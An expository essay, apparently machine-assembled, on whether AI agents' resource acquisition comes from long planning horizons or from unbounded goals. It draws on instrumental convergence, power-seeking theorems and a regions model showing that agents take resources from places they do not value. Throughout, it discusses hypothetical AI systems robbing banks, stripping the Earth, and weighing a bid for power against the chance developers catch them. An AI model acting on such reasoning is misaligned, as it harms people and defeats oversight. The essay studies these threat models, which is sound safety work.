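# Whether Resource Acquisition Comes from Long Horizons or from Unbounded Goals

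## Why agents might gather resources, and two suggested causes

Resource acquisition means gaining control of money, energy, matter, computing power or other general means to serve some further goal. A family does this when it saves for a house, and a company does it when it raises capital. An artificial agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that has goals and chooses its actions to achieve them. Many writers on AI risk expect capable agents to gather resources almost whatever their goals are, and they worry because people need the same energy and matter.

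It is less clear why an agent would gather resources. One explanation is that an agent that cares about the distant future has reason to acquire resources now, because they will continue to be useful. The other is that the agent's goal is unbounded, so more can always be done for it and more resources always have a use. The two explanations are easy to confuse because the standard example in this literature, a machine that tries to make as many paperclips as possible forever, has both features. But they have different implications for how to build an agent that plans far ahead and still leaves most of the world alone.

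### Goals, means and expected utility

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article of about 2016 from an online reference work on AI safety, illustrates the difference with air travel. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but it would be a mistake to infer that passengers enjoy buying tickets, since they bought them to get somewhere.

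The usual model of such choices comes from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A rational agent in this model takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Take a robot whose only final goal is to win games of chess, an example that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Suppose (the figures are invented) that it has time for 100 games, that its utility is the number of games it wins, and that on its present computer it wins 60% of them. It could instead give up the time of ten games to get hold of a faster computer. The attempt has a 70% chance of success, after which the robot would win 90% of the remaining 90 games, or 81 on average. If the attempt fails, it plays those 90 games on the old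 machine and wins 54. The expected utility of trying is

$$0.7 \times 81 + 0.3 \times 54 = 72.9,$$

against 60 for playing straight away, so the robot goes after the computer. Its utility function counts wins and has no entry for computers. If the chance of success were below about 22%, the robot would do better to sit down and play.

Omohundro defends modelling agents as maximisers of expected utility by arguing that agents who depart from this model waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off by their own standards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) doubts that such arguments show every highly optimised agent maximises expected utility, but uses the model anyway because it is standard in the field and compatible with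 any ranking of outcomes.

### Instrumental convergence

A chess robot would have reason to acquire a faster computer, and so, plausibly, would a robot that folds proteins or forecasts the weather. Omohundro (2007) generalised this point in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008. He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including tendencies to protect themselves and acquire resources. Every computation and physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work), and so, in a sentence that Arbital quotes from the paper, "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources". Omohundro (2013) restates the argument in *Rational agents have universal drives*, where the chess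 robot seeks computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and eventually breaks into computers and robs banks, because a utility function that counts only wins puts no penalty on either.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, stated the idea in the form philosophers now discuss, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and resources. Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. Most adults, for example, file a tax return whatever their other goals, without feeling a drive to do so.

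Bostrom thinks a very capable AI would have reason to gather more resources than it needs to keep itself running, even without the social rivalry that partly drives people to seek wealth for status and mates. Mature technology could turn generic matter and energy into almost anything useful to the agent, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Getting more resources would also take far less effort. Once an agent can build a space probe that copies itself, a single successful launch could begin the settlement of a large part of the observable universe, so even a slight benefit might justify the effort.

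### Two explanations

It made sense for the chess robot to seek a faster computer because it had ninety games left in which to use the machine, and each extra win counted as much as the one before. Changing the figures can separate these two reasons.

If the robot has time for only twelve games, it has no reason to get the computer. Getting it still takes up ten games, and the robot would win at most 1.8 of the remaining two on average, against 7.2 if it simply plays all twelve. The robot also has almost no reason to get the computer if it has time for 100 games but its goal is to win one, no matter which. If the games are independent, its chance of failing to win any on the old computer is 0.4<sup>100</sup>, or less than one in 10<sup>39</sup>, so a faster machine could barely improve its odds.

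The horizon explanation generalises from the twelve-game robot. An agent's horizon is how far into the future the outcomes it cares about extend, and on this view agents accumulate resources because their horizon is long enough to make the resources worth gathering. Omohundro uses this idea when he remarks that rational systems will want resources sooner because they can then use them for longer. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation likewise starts from a final goal that "extends some way into the future". He also lists a very high discount rate, meaning a steep preference for near results over later ones, among the reasons a superintelligence might leave a technology undeveloped. The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues give the most explicit version. In a 2021 passage quoted in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), they conjecture that the best policies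 for agents who barely discount the future tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around.

The unbounded-goal explanation, which generalises from the robot that needs a single win, is that agents accumulate resources because their goals can always be served further. Arbital gives a sufficient condition for an agent to use every joule of energy within its reach: for every plan it could follow, another plan uses one more joule and has higher expected utility. Hunger doesn't meet this condition. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that people care a great deal about eating, and most would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, but food is cheap enough today that wanting it is compatible with being a good person.

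A single open-ended goal may be enough to make an agent keep gathering resources, even if its other goals are easily met. *Can the AI be satisfied*, part of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes this argument by comparison with people. A person's need for oxygen is soon met, but their wish to make the world better may never be, which leaves their preferences as a whole open-ended. Similarly, an AI might satisfy nearly all of its goals with the output of one nuclear power station and still have a use for the rest of the universe because of the one goal left over.

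Bostrom uses both explanations within a few pages. He says better cognition would be enormously valuable in one special case, where an agent has "fairly unbounded" goals and a chance of reaching superintelligence before anyone else. His thesis doesn't require a choice between the two explanations, since he claims only that it applies to a wide range of goals.

### Four cases

To see where the explanations disagree, one needs goals that have one feature without the other. The following four assignments supply every combination.

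| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded goal** | Fetch a carton of milk within ten minutes | Keep one painting intact for a thousand years |
| **Unbounded goal** | Make as many paperclips as possible in the next hour | Make as many paperclips as possible, ever |

The milk-fetcher needs only one carton and doesn't care what happens after ten minutes. The one-hour paperclip maker doesn't care what happens after its deadline either, but until then it always prefers to make more paperclips. Physics limits how many it can make in an hour, but its goal is "unbounded" here in the sense that one more paperclip always counts for something. The word also has stricter senses. The painting's keeper has to look after one painting for a thousand years. An intact painting cannot become more intact, so if the keeper succeeds for the whole period, it has nothing further to want. The last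 agent's goal is unbounded like the paperclip maker's, and it has no deadline.

Both explanations predict that the agent that makes paperclips forever will gather many resources and that the milk-fetcher will gather few, so those two cases cannot decide between them. The explanations differ on the other two cases. If long horizons are the cause, the painting's keeper should gather resources and the one-hour paperclip maker should not. If unbounded goals are the cause, the predictions swap. Accumulation might also require both, in which case only the agent that makes paperclips forever is a worry, or either might be enough, in which case only the milk-fetcher is safe. Arbital's own example of an exception does not help to choose, because that agent has both a limited horizon and bounded goals. It has a penalty for side effects, and limited effort can satisfy its goals within a limited region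 of space and a limited stretch of time.

The choice between the two causes has practical consequences for a principal (someone who needs an agent to act for them) who cares mostly about the near future. The painting's present owner, for example, may care little about anything beyond the next few years but want a caretaker with a much longer view, perhaps because buyers today pay less for a picture that nobody will look after. If long horizons cause agents to accumulate resources, a more patient caretaker is a risk, and the owner should prefer one as short-sighted as the owner. If unbounded goals are the cause, the caretaker's patience is harmless as long as its goal stays modest, so the owner should put the effort into specifying that goal. It is also unclear whether a short-sighted person can coherently want such a delegate at all.

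### Whether an incentive exists, how strong it is, and what it must outweigh

An owner may learn very little from a true claim that an agent would have a reason to acquire resources. The incentive could be slight or strong, and the model predicts that the agent will act on it only if it outweighs the combined disadvantages of acquiring them.

That some incentive exists is easy to show if extra options come free. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the result for an agent whose set of available policies grows from Π<sub>1</sub> to a larger set Π<sub>2</sub> that contains it, while its goal and its environment stay the same:

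$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \;\ge\; \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi).$$

Here V is the expected value of following a policy, and "sup" is the best value the agent can achieve. The agent can ignore the new options, so they cannot leave it worse off. But the two sides of the inequality may be equal, in which case the new options are worth nothing to the agent.

Tarsney identifies a condition under which resources are worth something to an agent. An agent's position can be described as the set of gambles over outcomes that it could bring about. If a new position widens that set in every direction, an agent with almost any preferences strictly gains by moving there and will run at least a small risk to do so. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might have this effect, although Tarsney concedes that the claim idealises a good deal. Utilities in the model all lie between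 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, so this weak incentive can arise without an unbounded goal or a long horizon. The condition excludes an agent that can already guarantee some outcome, because its set of gambles cannot widen any further in the direction of that outcome.

The strength of an agent's incentive to gather resources depends on how much more it expects to achieve with them. For the robot that counts its wins, the faster computer means 27 more wins if the attempt to get it succeeds, or 18.9 in expectation. For the robot that needs one win, the computer raises the probability of success by an amount far too small to notice, but above zero.

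Acquiring resources can also mean giving something up. The win-counting robot gave up ten games, which it values at six wins, and still made a large net gain. The robot that needs one win would accept the faster computer if it lost no games by doing so. It would not give up ten games for a 70% chance of a faster machine, because playing those games improves its chance of winning at least once by more. Outside the chess example, the drawbacks of acquisition are harder to list. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* mentions time, changes to the environment and the responses that acquisition may provoke. Bostrom grants that investing in more resources may often not be worthwhile for agents that cannot expand easily or that have rivals of similar power.

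Whether a plan is worth choosing also depends on the agent's other options. In another of Arbital's airfare examples, paying $20,000 for a flight to San Francisco will get you there, but it is a poor plan if someone else sells the same flight for $400. An agent could get resources through conflict with people, but it would expect to lose a lot in the process, and how much depends on who is likely to win. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that an AI's readiness to attack depends on how well it expects to do by cooperating compared with the alternative. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity is therefore less dangerous than a very powerful one, because it is less likely to succeed and has less motive to try.

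Thorstad splits Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis into the claim that certain means would help with many goals and the claim that many agents would pursue those means. The second does not follow from the first. Money would help with many of a person's goals, but that does not mean they would rob a bank if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad adds a third, much stronger claim, that agents would pursue these means to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Agents can acquire resources without going that far, as people do when they earn a salary. The arguments for catastrophe need the third claim, and Thorstad finds that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish it.

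## What it means for a goal to be bounded, and why that might end accumulation

People use "bounded" for at least four properties of a goal. The agent's utility may have an upper limit, the agent may be able to complete the goal, the goal may concern only a small part of the world, or nothing may count after a certain date. The claim that bounded goals stop agents from accumulating resources is much more plausible for some of these properties than for others.

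### Four kinds of bound

A utility function is bounded if it has a ceiling, meaning a number that the utility of no outcome exceeds. It doesn't matter whether any outcome reaches that number. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal to train AI systems to value each further unit of resources less than the one before, uses a function of this kind:

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}.$$

Here w is the agent's wealth in dollars, and α is a positive number that controls how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. If α is 0.01, the first dollar adds about 0.01 to the agent's utility, and a dollar on top of $1,000 adds about 1/22,000 as much. Utility approaches 1 but never reaches it, so every extra dollar adds some utility. Forethought concedes that these agents would still prefer more resources to fewer, all else equal.

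An agent whose utility is 1 if there are at least a million paperclips, and 0 otherwise, has the same ceiling but can reach it. The millionth paperclip brings its utility to 1, and any more add nothing. This goal is satiable, which means that some attainable outcome fulfils it completely. Attainability matters because an agent that wanted 10<sup>100</sup> paperclips would also have a maximum utility of 1, but the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. If that agent gave any credence to the estimate being far too low, it would still have a use for every atom.

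We can't predict much about an agent's behavior just from knowing that its utility has an upper bound, because a change of units can create one. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips, and physics limits that number to N. Dividing by N gives utilities between 0 and 1, but the agent still ranks all its options the same way and wants steel just as much.

A narrow-scope goal concerns only a small part of the world, such as one painting or one bank account. A deadline goal succeeds or fails at a stated time. Neither property implies that the agent can fully achieve the goal. There is no highest possible bank balance, and an agent with one hour to make as many paperclips as possible can always do better by making one more within the hour. A goal can also be satiable, meaning that it can be fully achieved, and still be enormous in scope. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had to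 reach people across the world, and it ended once the disease was gone.

| Goal | Utility has a ceiling | Satiable | Narrow scope | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain wealth, valued at 1 − e<sup>−αw</sup> | Yes | No | No | No |
| Eradicate smallpox | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Raise one bank balance as high as possible | No | No | Yes | No |
| Make as many paperclips as possible in the next hour | No | No | No | Yes |
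| Fetch one carton of milk within ten minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some writers on AI safety want several of these properties at once. *Task goal*, a reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), defines a "task" as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time, with limited effort. Its example of a goal that isn't a task comes from Disney's version of "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron and the broomstick keeps adding water until the workshop floods. The broomstick is plainly not acting on a task, even though the order sounds like one because a cauldron is small and soon full.

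### The argument from satiability

The best case for expecting an agent with a bounded goal to stop gathering resources applies to satiable goals. It runs as follows.

1. Resources matter to the agent only for what they do for its goal.
2. Some finite amount of resources is enough to fulfil the goal completely.
3. Beyond that amount, more resources are worth nothing to the agent.
4. Getting more resources costs the agent something.
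5. So the agent stops once it has enough.

An agent that wants a million paperclips needs roughly a tonne of steel. If it values steel only for making paperclips, acquiring a second tonne would take effort and bring no benefit, so it stops at one. This argument is valid, but each of its premises could be false.

An agent might come to value resources for their own sake. Forethought points out that many training tasks will require AI systems to acquire resources, so training is likely to reinforce acquisition, and developers may find it extremely hard to prevent a general drive for resources. An agent with such a drive would go back for the second tonne even with no more paperclips to make. Forethought offers this conjecture about training as a reason to shape the drive instead of counting on its absence. If the conjecture is right, developers can't reliably predict when an agent will stop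 acquiring resources from the goal they wrote down.

A bounded goal may also take a vast amount of resources to fulfil. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) recounts Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis might consume the Earth to build supercomputers, even though a single proof would satisfy it. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by the AI-risk researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, imagines an AI that is content with a single galaxy, which would not make people safe if that galaxy were ours. An AI that needed only a few solar systems would still begin on Earth, and the most direct way to reach the others might be to extract so much from this planet that nobody could live here.

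A satiable goal is therefore reassuring only if people can easily spare what would satisfy it. Redwood Research calls such preferences "cheaply satisfied" and gives examples such as an AI's desire for a grader to score its work highly. Developers could provide that at almost no expense. But some preferences that are harder to satisfy look very similar from outside. An AI might want high scores because they would help it gain power in the long run, in which case the score alone would not satisfy it.

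Once an agent has fulfilled a satiable goal, further resources are by definition worth nothing to it. This is not true of Forethought's agents, whose utility never stops rising. It also depends on the agent knowing that it has succeeded and expecting its success to last. Otherwise, it might use more resources to recount its paperclips or guard them.

The premise about cost is easy to misread, because what counts as a cost depends on what the agent cares about. Energy, effort and the anger of the neighbours are all costs to a person, but an agent that cares only about having a million paperclips is indifferent to them unless they put the paperclips at risk. Once its utility is 1, it stays at 1 whether the agent sits still or digs up a mountain of iron ore. Expected utility theory doesn't predict that such an agent stops, because the two options are tied, and some accident of the agent's design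 will settle which one it takes.

Designers could break the tie with a small penalty for acquiring resources. If the agent loses a thousandth of a unit of utility for every tonne of steel it acquires, it ends up with 0.999 by taking one tonne and 0.998 by taking two, so it takes one. The penalty has to cover everything the agent might acquire, or the agent will have no reason to leave the exempt resources alone. A risk of losing what it already has would also break the tie. Redwood Research proposes that developers satisfy an AI's cheap preferences only as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously, so a contented AI would risk losing what it has if it behaved dangerously.

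### Many satiable wants and one that is not

Even if every premise holds for one of an agent's goals, the agent may have other goals, and a single open-ended goal may be enough to keep it gathering resources. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the need for oxygen, which is soon met, with the desire for wealth, which is harder to satisfy, and argue that an agent with both kinds of preference is insatiable overall.

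The arithmetic is simple if the preferences do add up. Let r be the agent's resources, and let

$$U(r) = S(r) + \varepsilon\, I(r),$$

where S is the satiable part, which stops rising at some amount r*, and I is a part that always rises. The positive number ε is the weight on the insatiable part. Above r*, extra resources add nothing to S and still add something to I, so they raise U however small ε may be. Any number of satiable wants could go into S without changing this.

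Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely it is that at least one of them will be hard or impossible to satisfy. As a made-up example, suppose an AI has fifty goals, each with an independent 5% chance of being insatiable. The chance that all fifty are satiable is less than 8%. This argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that training will happen to produce an AI with no open-ended goals.

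But an agent that would prefer more resources may do very little to get them, depending on ε and on what it has to lose. Redwood Research considers an AI whose preferences are 90% cheaply satisfied and 10% ambitious, where the ambitious part wants power that its developers would never give it. Once the developers have met the first set of preferences, the AI has only its ambitious ones left to work for, so in effect it becomes wholly ambitious. Redwood Research notes that, unlike an AI that was ambitious all along, this one still has a satisfied part that cares a great deal about not getting caught.

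A small calculation shows how much that difference can matter. Say the cheap preferences are worth 0.9 to the AI when its developers meet them, and complete success for the ambitious part is worth another 0.1. The AI could make a bid for power that succeeds with probability p. Success would give it everything it wants, worth 1, and failure would leave it with nothing. Cooperating is worth 0.9 for certain, so the AI makes the attempt only if p is above 0.9. With a weight of ε on the ambitious part and 1 − ε on the rest, the condition becomes

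$$p > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

An AI with a 1% weight on ambition would need to be more than 99% sure of success before trying to take more resources. If its developers had left its easily satisfied preferences unmet, it would have nothing to lose, so any chance of success would be worth taking. When the AI can take resources without risk, success is certain and any positive weight on ambition is enough. A small insatiable part therefore determines what an agent does when taking more is safe, but has much less influence when taking more is dangerous.

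This result depends on the ambitious part never being worth more than 0.1, whatever the AI achieved. Suppose instead that each paperclip is worth a billionth as much as all the cheap preferences together, however many paperclips the AI already has. A 1% chance of 200 billion paperclips is then worth twice as much as the cheap preferences, so the AI would give them up for that chance. A bound on utility can therefore be useful even when the agent can never reach it. The agent still wants more, but it will only risk so much to get it, which is why Forethought thinks modest payments could buy the cooperation of risk-averse AIs.

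Thorstad calls the dangerous case "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so highly that an achievable amount of progress on it could outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. Thorstad accepts that AI systems will have goals that are somewhat off target, but some errors are harmless, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Thorstad objects that nobody has shown the error will be large enough for swamping. In one well-known training failure, an agent that was supposed to open chests learned to collect keys instead, but it was a very simple system, and a modern language model can explain why hoarding keys misses the point.

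Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, already far from the best language model available, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about swamping, because a model may know exactly what people want and give the right answer in conversation without putting much weight on it when it acts. Still, the argument from summed preferences doesn't fill the gap Thorstad identifies. It gives good reason to expect some insatiable preference in a complicated agent, but doesn't support any particular estimate of that preference's weight.

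### Why an agent takes from places it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model that divides the world into separate regions, which makes it possible to check whether a narrow goal keeps an agent from taking resources. An agent that cares only about one painting, for example, would seem to have no reason to take anyone's farmland.

Each region is in some state. At every step the agent shares out its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are open only to an agent that has committed the right resources, and some actions yield new resources, which the agent can then use anywhere. When the agent halts, its utility is the sum

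$$U(s) = \sum_i U_i(s_i),$$

where s<sub>i</sub> is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to a region if U<sub>i</sub> is the same whatever state the region ends up in. Suppose that people live in region h and that the agent is indifferent to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back the resources it uses and yields some extra. Their example is solar panels, which take a lot of energy to build but later produce more than that. Suppose the agent doesn't care what state region h is in, and let u be the most it can achieve in all the other regions without taking anything from h. If a cheap lunch in h would supply the resources for a plan worth more than u elsewhere, then every optimal plan takes resources from h. This is because a plan that takes nothing from h achieves at most u in the other regions, while the plan that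 uses the cheap lunch achieves more than u there and loses nothing in h.

The agent needs no hostility towards the people in h, and a little goodwill would not save them. If Δu<sub>h</sub> is the most that the state of region h could matter to the agent, every optimal plan still takes resources from h as long as those resources make possible a plan b, for the other regions, with

$$U(b) > u + \Delta u_h.$$

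Yudkowsky and Soares give a real example with the same structure. Many people care about chimpanzees, and some work hard to protect them, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood.

People took the chimpanzees' habitat even though they had plenty of other land, because they could use both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue similarly that, even if energy were easier to collect in space, an AI would spare the Earth only if stripping it took more resources than it yielded. They find it implausible that it would, since a square metre of land receives on the order of 10<sup>7</sup> joules of sunlight a day and holds on the order of 10<sup>8</sup> joules in living matter.

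Those figures measure what an agent could gain, but the argument also requires an estimate of what it would take to overcome human resistance. In *From the MIRI Blog*, a summary of the work for general readers, Bensinger (2015) says that the resources have to be more useful than what is given up to extract them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with people as long as trade brought in more than force did, but they expect that to change if the agent became much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

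In the toy world used to illustrate the model, every region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which destroys the bit permanently, or spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain at least m zeros in total, every optimal plan burns all or all but one of the bits in region h, which the agent doesn't care about, and uses the energy to turn zeros into 1s elsewhere.

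The result changes if the agent has less left to do. Suppose each region has eight bits, and the regions the agent cares about contain only three zeros. The agent burns three bits in region h to turn those zeros into 1s, and has then achieved everything it could want. The remaining five bits in h are useless to it. The proof that it must take them no longer works, because it requires that the extra resources make a strictly better outcome possible, and no better outcome exists.

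In this toy world, however, burning a bit has no downside for the agent, so a plan that burns the other five bits for no reason is exactly as good by its standards as one that spares them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this more generally. If a region to which the agent is indifferent contains a cheap lunch, and an optimal plan leaves spare the resources the cheap lunch needs, then at least one optimal plan takes something from that region. The contented paperclip agent faced the same tie over its mountain of iron ore, and satiation breaks the tie only if acquiring resources has some downside for the agent.

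In the model, narrow scope seems to be a poor safeguard on its own. An agent that cares about only one region is indifferent to all the others, so narrowing its goal enlarges the part of the world it values only for resources. Omohundro's chess robot, which cares only about the chessboard, robs banks for this reason. Narrowness can help indirectly, because a small part of the world often takes few resources to perfect. Preserving a painting, for example, may take only a dry room and a good lock. But some narrow goals can take far more, as in Minsky's example of a machine that consumes a planet to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

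Proposals for limited AI systems use this indirect benefit. According to *Task AGI*, another entry in the Alignment Forum's reference pages, an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to handle a very wide range of problems) that carries out only limited tasks does not have to be as powerful as possible. Its designers could in principle restrict it to the power its tasks require, but they would have to impose that restriction themselves. Yudkowsky warns in *Limited AGI* that gaining material and cognitive power helps with goals "in all sorts of places", so designers would presumably have to remove the incentive to gain power in each of them.

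Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model is simple. The agent finds the best plan without error, every action has a known result, and the regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. Delay also doesn't matter to the agent, because its utility depends only on the state of the world when it halts. Solar panels that take fifty years to generate the energy used to build them are therefore as much a "cheap lunch" in this model as panels that take one year, although an agent that cared only about the next ten years would have no use for the fifty-year panels.

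## What a long horizon is, and why patience might drive accumulation

Most agents care when they get something as well as how much they get, unlike the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Resources take time to gather and more time to use, so whether they are worth gathering depends partly on how an agent weighs later results against earlier ones.

### Discounting, deadlines and planning

Economists and AI researchers usually describe an agent's patience with a discount factor, written γ. This is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to a result one period later. A result two periods away gets a weight of γ<sup>2</sup>, and one that is t periods away gets γ<sup>t</sup>. If R<sub>t</sub> is what the agent receives in period t, it tries to maximise the total

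$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t.$$

An agent with a discount factor near 1 is patient, and one with a discount factor near 0 is myopic. The number means little without the length of the period it applies to. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose period is one day gives a result one year away less than 3% of the weight it gives the same result today.

Suppose an agent can give up 1 unit of something now and receive 3 units ten periods later. Those 3 units are worth 3γ<sup>10</sup> to it today.

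| Discount factor | Present value of 3 units in ten periods | Does the agent invest? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.003 | No |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | Yes, barely |
| 0.99 | 2.71 | Yes |

An agent that can invest one unit now and receive three after ten periods will do so if its discount factor is above about 0.896. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would invest only for a return of more than 1,024 units. But if the three units arrived after a single period, any discount factor above one third would be enough, so the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would invest too. To predict whether an agent will accumulate resources, we therefore need to know how quickly resources pay off as well as how patient the agent is.

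The example assumes that the third unit is worth as much to the agent as the first. If the agent could use only one unit in any period, the 3 units would be worth no more to it than 1. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, it would decline the swap, because it would be giving up something worth 1 for something worth 0.90. Economists study this interaction between patience and satiation in more detail in their models of saving.

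Another way to limit how far ahead an agent cares is a finite horizon, which gives full weight to everything up to some date and none to anything after it. With a horizon of nine periods, the agent would refuse the investment, and with a horizon of ten it would value the return at the full 3 units. Such an agent becomes less willing to invest as its deadline approaches, which is why the chess robot wanted a faster computer when it had 100 games left but not when it had twelve. By contrast, an agent with a constant discount factor and no end date would accept the same offer a hundred periods from now if it would accept it today.

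How far ahead an agent cares is also different from how far ahead it can plan. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, lists "planning" and "scale" separately among six abilities that make up goal-directed behaviour. A solicitor can draft a ninety-nine-year lease without caring what happens to the building after being paid. Conversely, a couple may care deeply about their unborn grandchildren without being able to predict what they will need. If anything, this uncertainty gives the couple a reason to save money, which will be useful in most cases, instead of buying something specific. An agent that cares about the distant future but can't foresee it might therefore want general-purpose resources more than one that could plan everything in advance.

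This distinction matters because customers will pay for planning. A company that wants an AI system to manage a ten-year construction project needs it to foresee problems ten years away, but doesn't obviously need it to be willing to sacrifice anything of its own for results that far off.

### Short-term goals and small-scale goals

Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an agent has reason to alter the world drastically only if it values very distant outcomes enough relative to near ones. Grace's example is a person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game. They shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better chess-playing, because the clock will run out first.

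The argument is convincing about slow investments. A player who enrols in a chess course during a game will run out of time before the course helps. But a player who can consult a chess program on a phone benefits within seconds, and caring only about the current game is no reason not to. Whether a horizon is short therefore depends on how fast the agent can acquire resources and use them. An AI system that could copy itself onto a thousand rented computers in five minutes would have fifty-five minutes left to use them in a one-hour task. The chess game also combines a short horizon with a bounded goal, since the player can do no better than win. Someone trying to win as many games as possible before midnight would have more use for extra computers, at least until too little time remained to benefit from them.

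Grace presents the argument as a possible gap in the case for AI catastrophe, and grants that AI systems could end up with long-term goals, either because developers train them to or because such goals arise on their own. But people seem to discount the future heavily in most decisions. They have goals for years ahead but rarely for a hundred years, so there may not be much money in training AI systems to have very long-term goals. It is also unclear whether training on short tasks would produce an agent that cares about the distant future. If it doesn't, the world might fill up with agents that pursue near-term aims more cleverly than people do but have no reason to undertake large schemes.

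Ngo is more inclined to expect long-term goals. Training tasks will be shorter and smaller than many of the jobs people want done, so training won't select directly for an interest in the next century. But evolution didn't select people for that either, and some people now hope to influence the world for centuries or millennia. Goals that an agent learns on a small scale may generalise to a larger one. Developers may also encourage this, because an AI system running a company would have to choose actions by their effects over years or decades. This is a plausible way for long-term goals to arise, but it doesn't tell us how often training would produce them. Most people's goals have not generalised this way, and they put little effort into influencing the distant future.

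Ngo's concept of a large-scale goal combines extent in time with extent in space. In this account, the reasoning from instrumental goals to dangerous influence-seeking applies only to agents whose final goals are large enough in scale to benefit from things like resources and technology, and who pursue those things even when doing so leads to extreme outcomes. This is a reasonable description of which agents to worry about, but it is less useful for working out what makes them dangerous, because a goal can be large in time without being large in space, or the reverse. For example, keeping one painting intact for a thousand years takes a long time but very little space, while making as many paperclips as possible in the next hour could take up a continent.

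Human history counts against the view that accumulation needs a long horizon. As Ngo points out, our species took over the planet without anyone planning over centuries. Many people each extended their own influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further afield, and the effects built up. So a population can accumulate a great deal even if none of its members looks very far ahead. This doesn't show that people were reasoning about resources over short horizons, because evolution may have given us a drive towards power for its own sake.

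### Power in a world with five states

Turner's theorems let us ask more precisely what patience contributes. They concern a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent moving between states. It has a finite list of states, a set of actions available in each, and a rule for where each action leads. A reward function assigns every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a larger discounted total reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked what optimal policies tend to have in common when the reward function varies but the world stays the same.

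A world smaller than the one in their paper is enough to show how the argument works.

```
OFF  <---  START  --->  HALL  --->  A
                          |
                          +------>  B
```

The agent begins at START and either shuts down or walks into the hall. If it shuts down, it stays in OFF forever. From the hall, it can wait for any length of time or enter room A or room B, where it stays forever.

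The hall seems to be a more powerful position than OFF, and Turner and colleagues define power in a way that agrees. They take the power of a state to be the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there, across a range of possible reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

V*<sub>R</sub>(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent can get from state s if its reward function is R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the power of OFF is 1/2, the average of a single draw. The power of the hall is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws, because the agent can settle in whichever of the hall,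 A and B has the highest reward.

Discounting has an advantage here over a fixed horizon. An older measure, empowerment, depends in simple worlds on how many states an agent could be in exactly n steps from now, so someone has to choose n. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether n is odd or even and does not converge as n grows.

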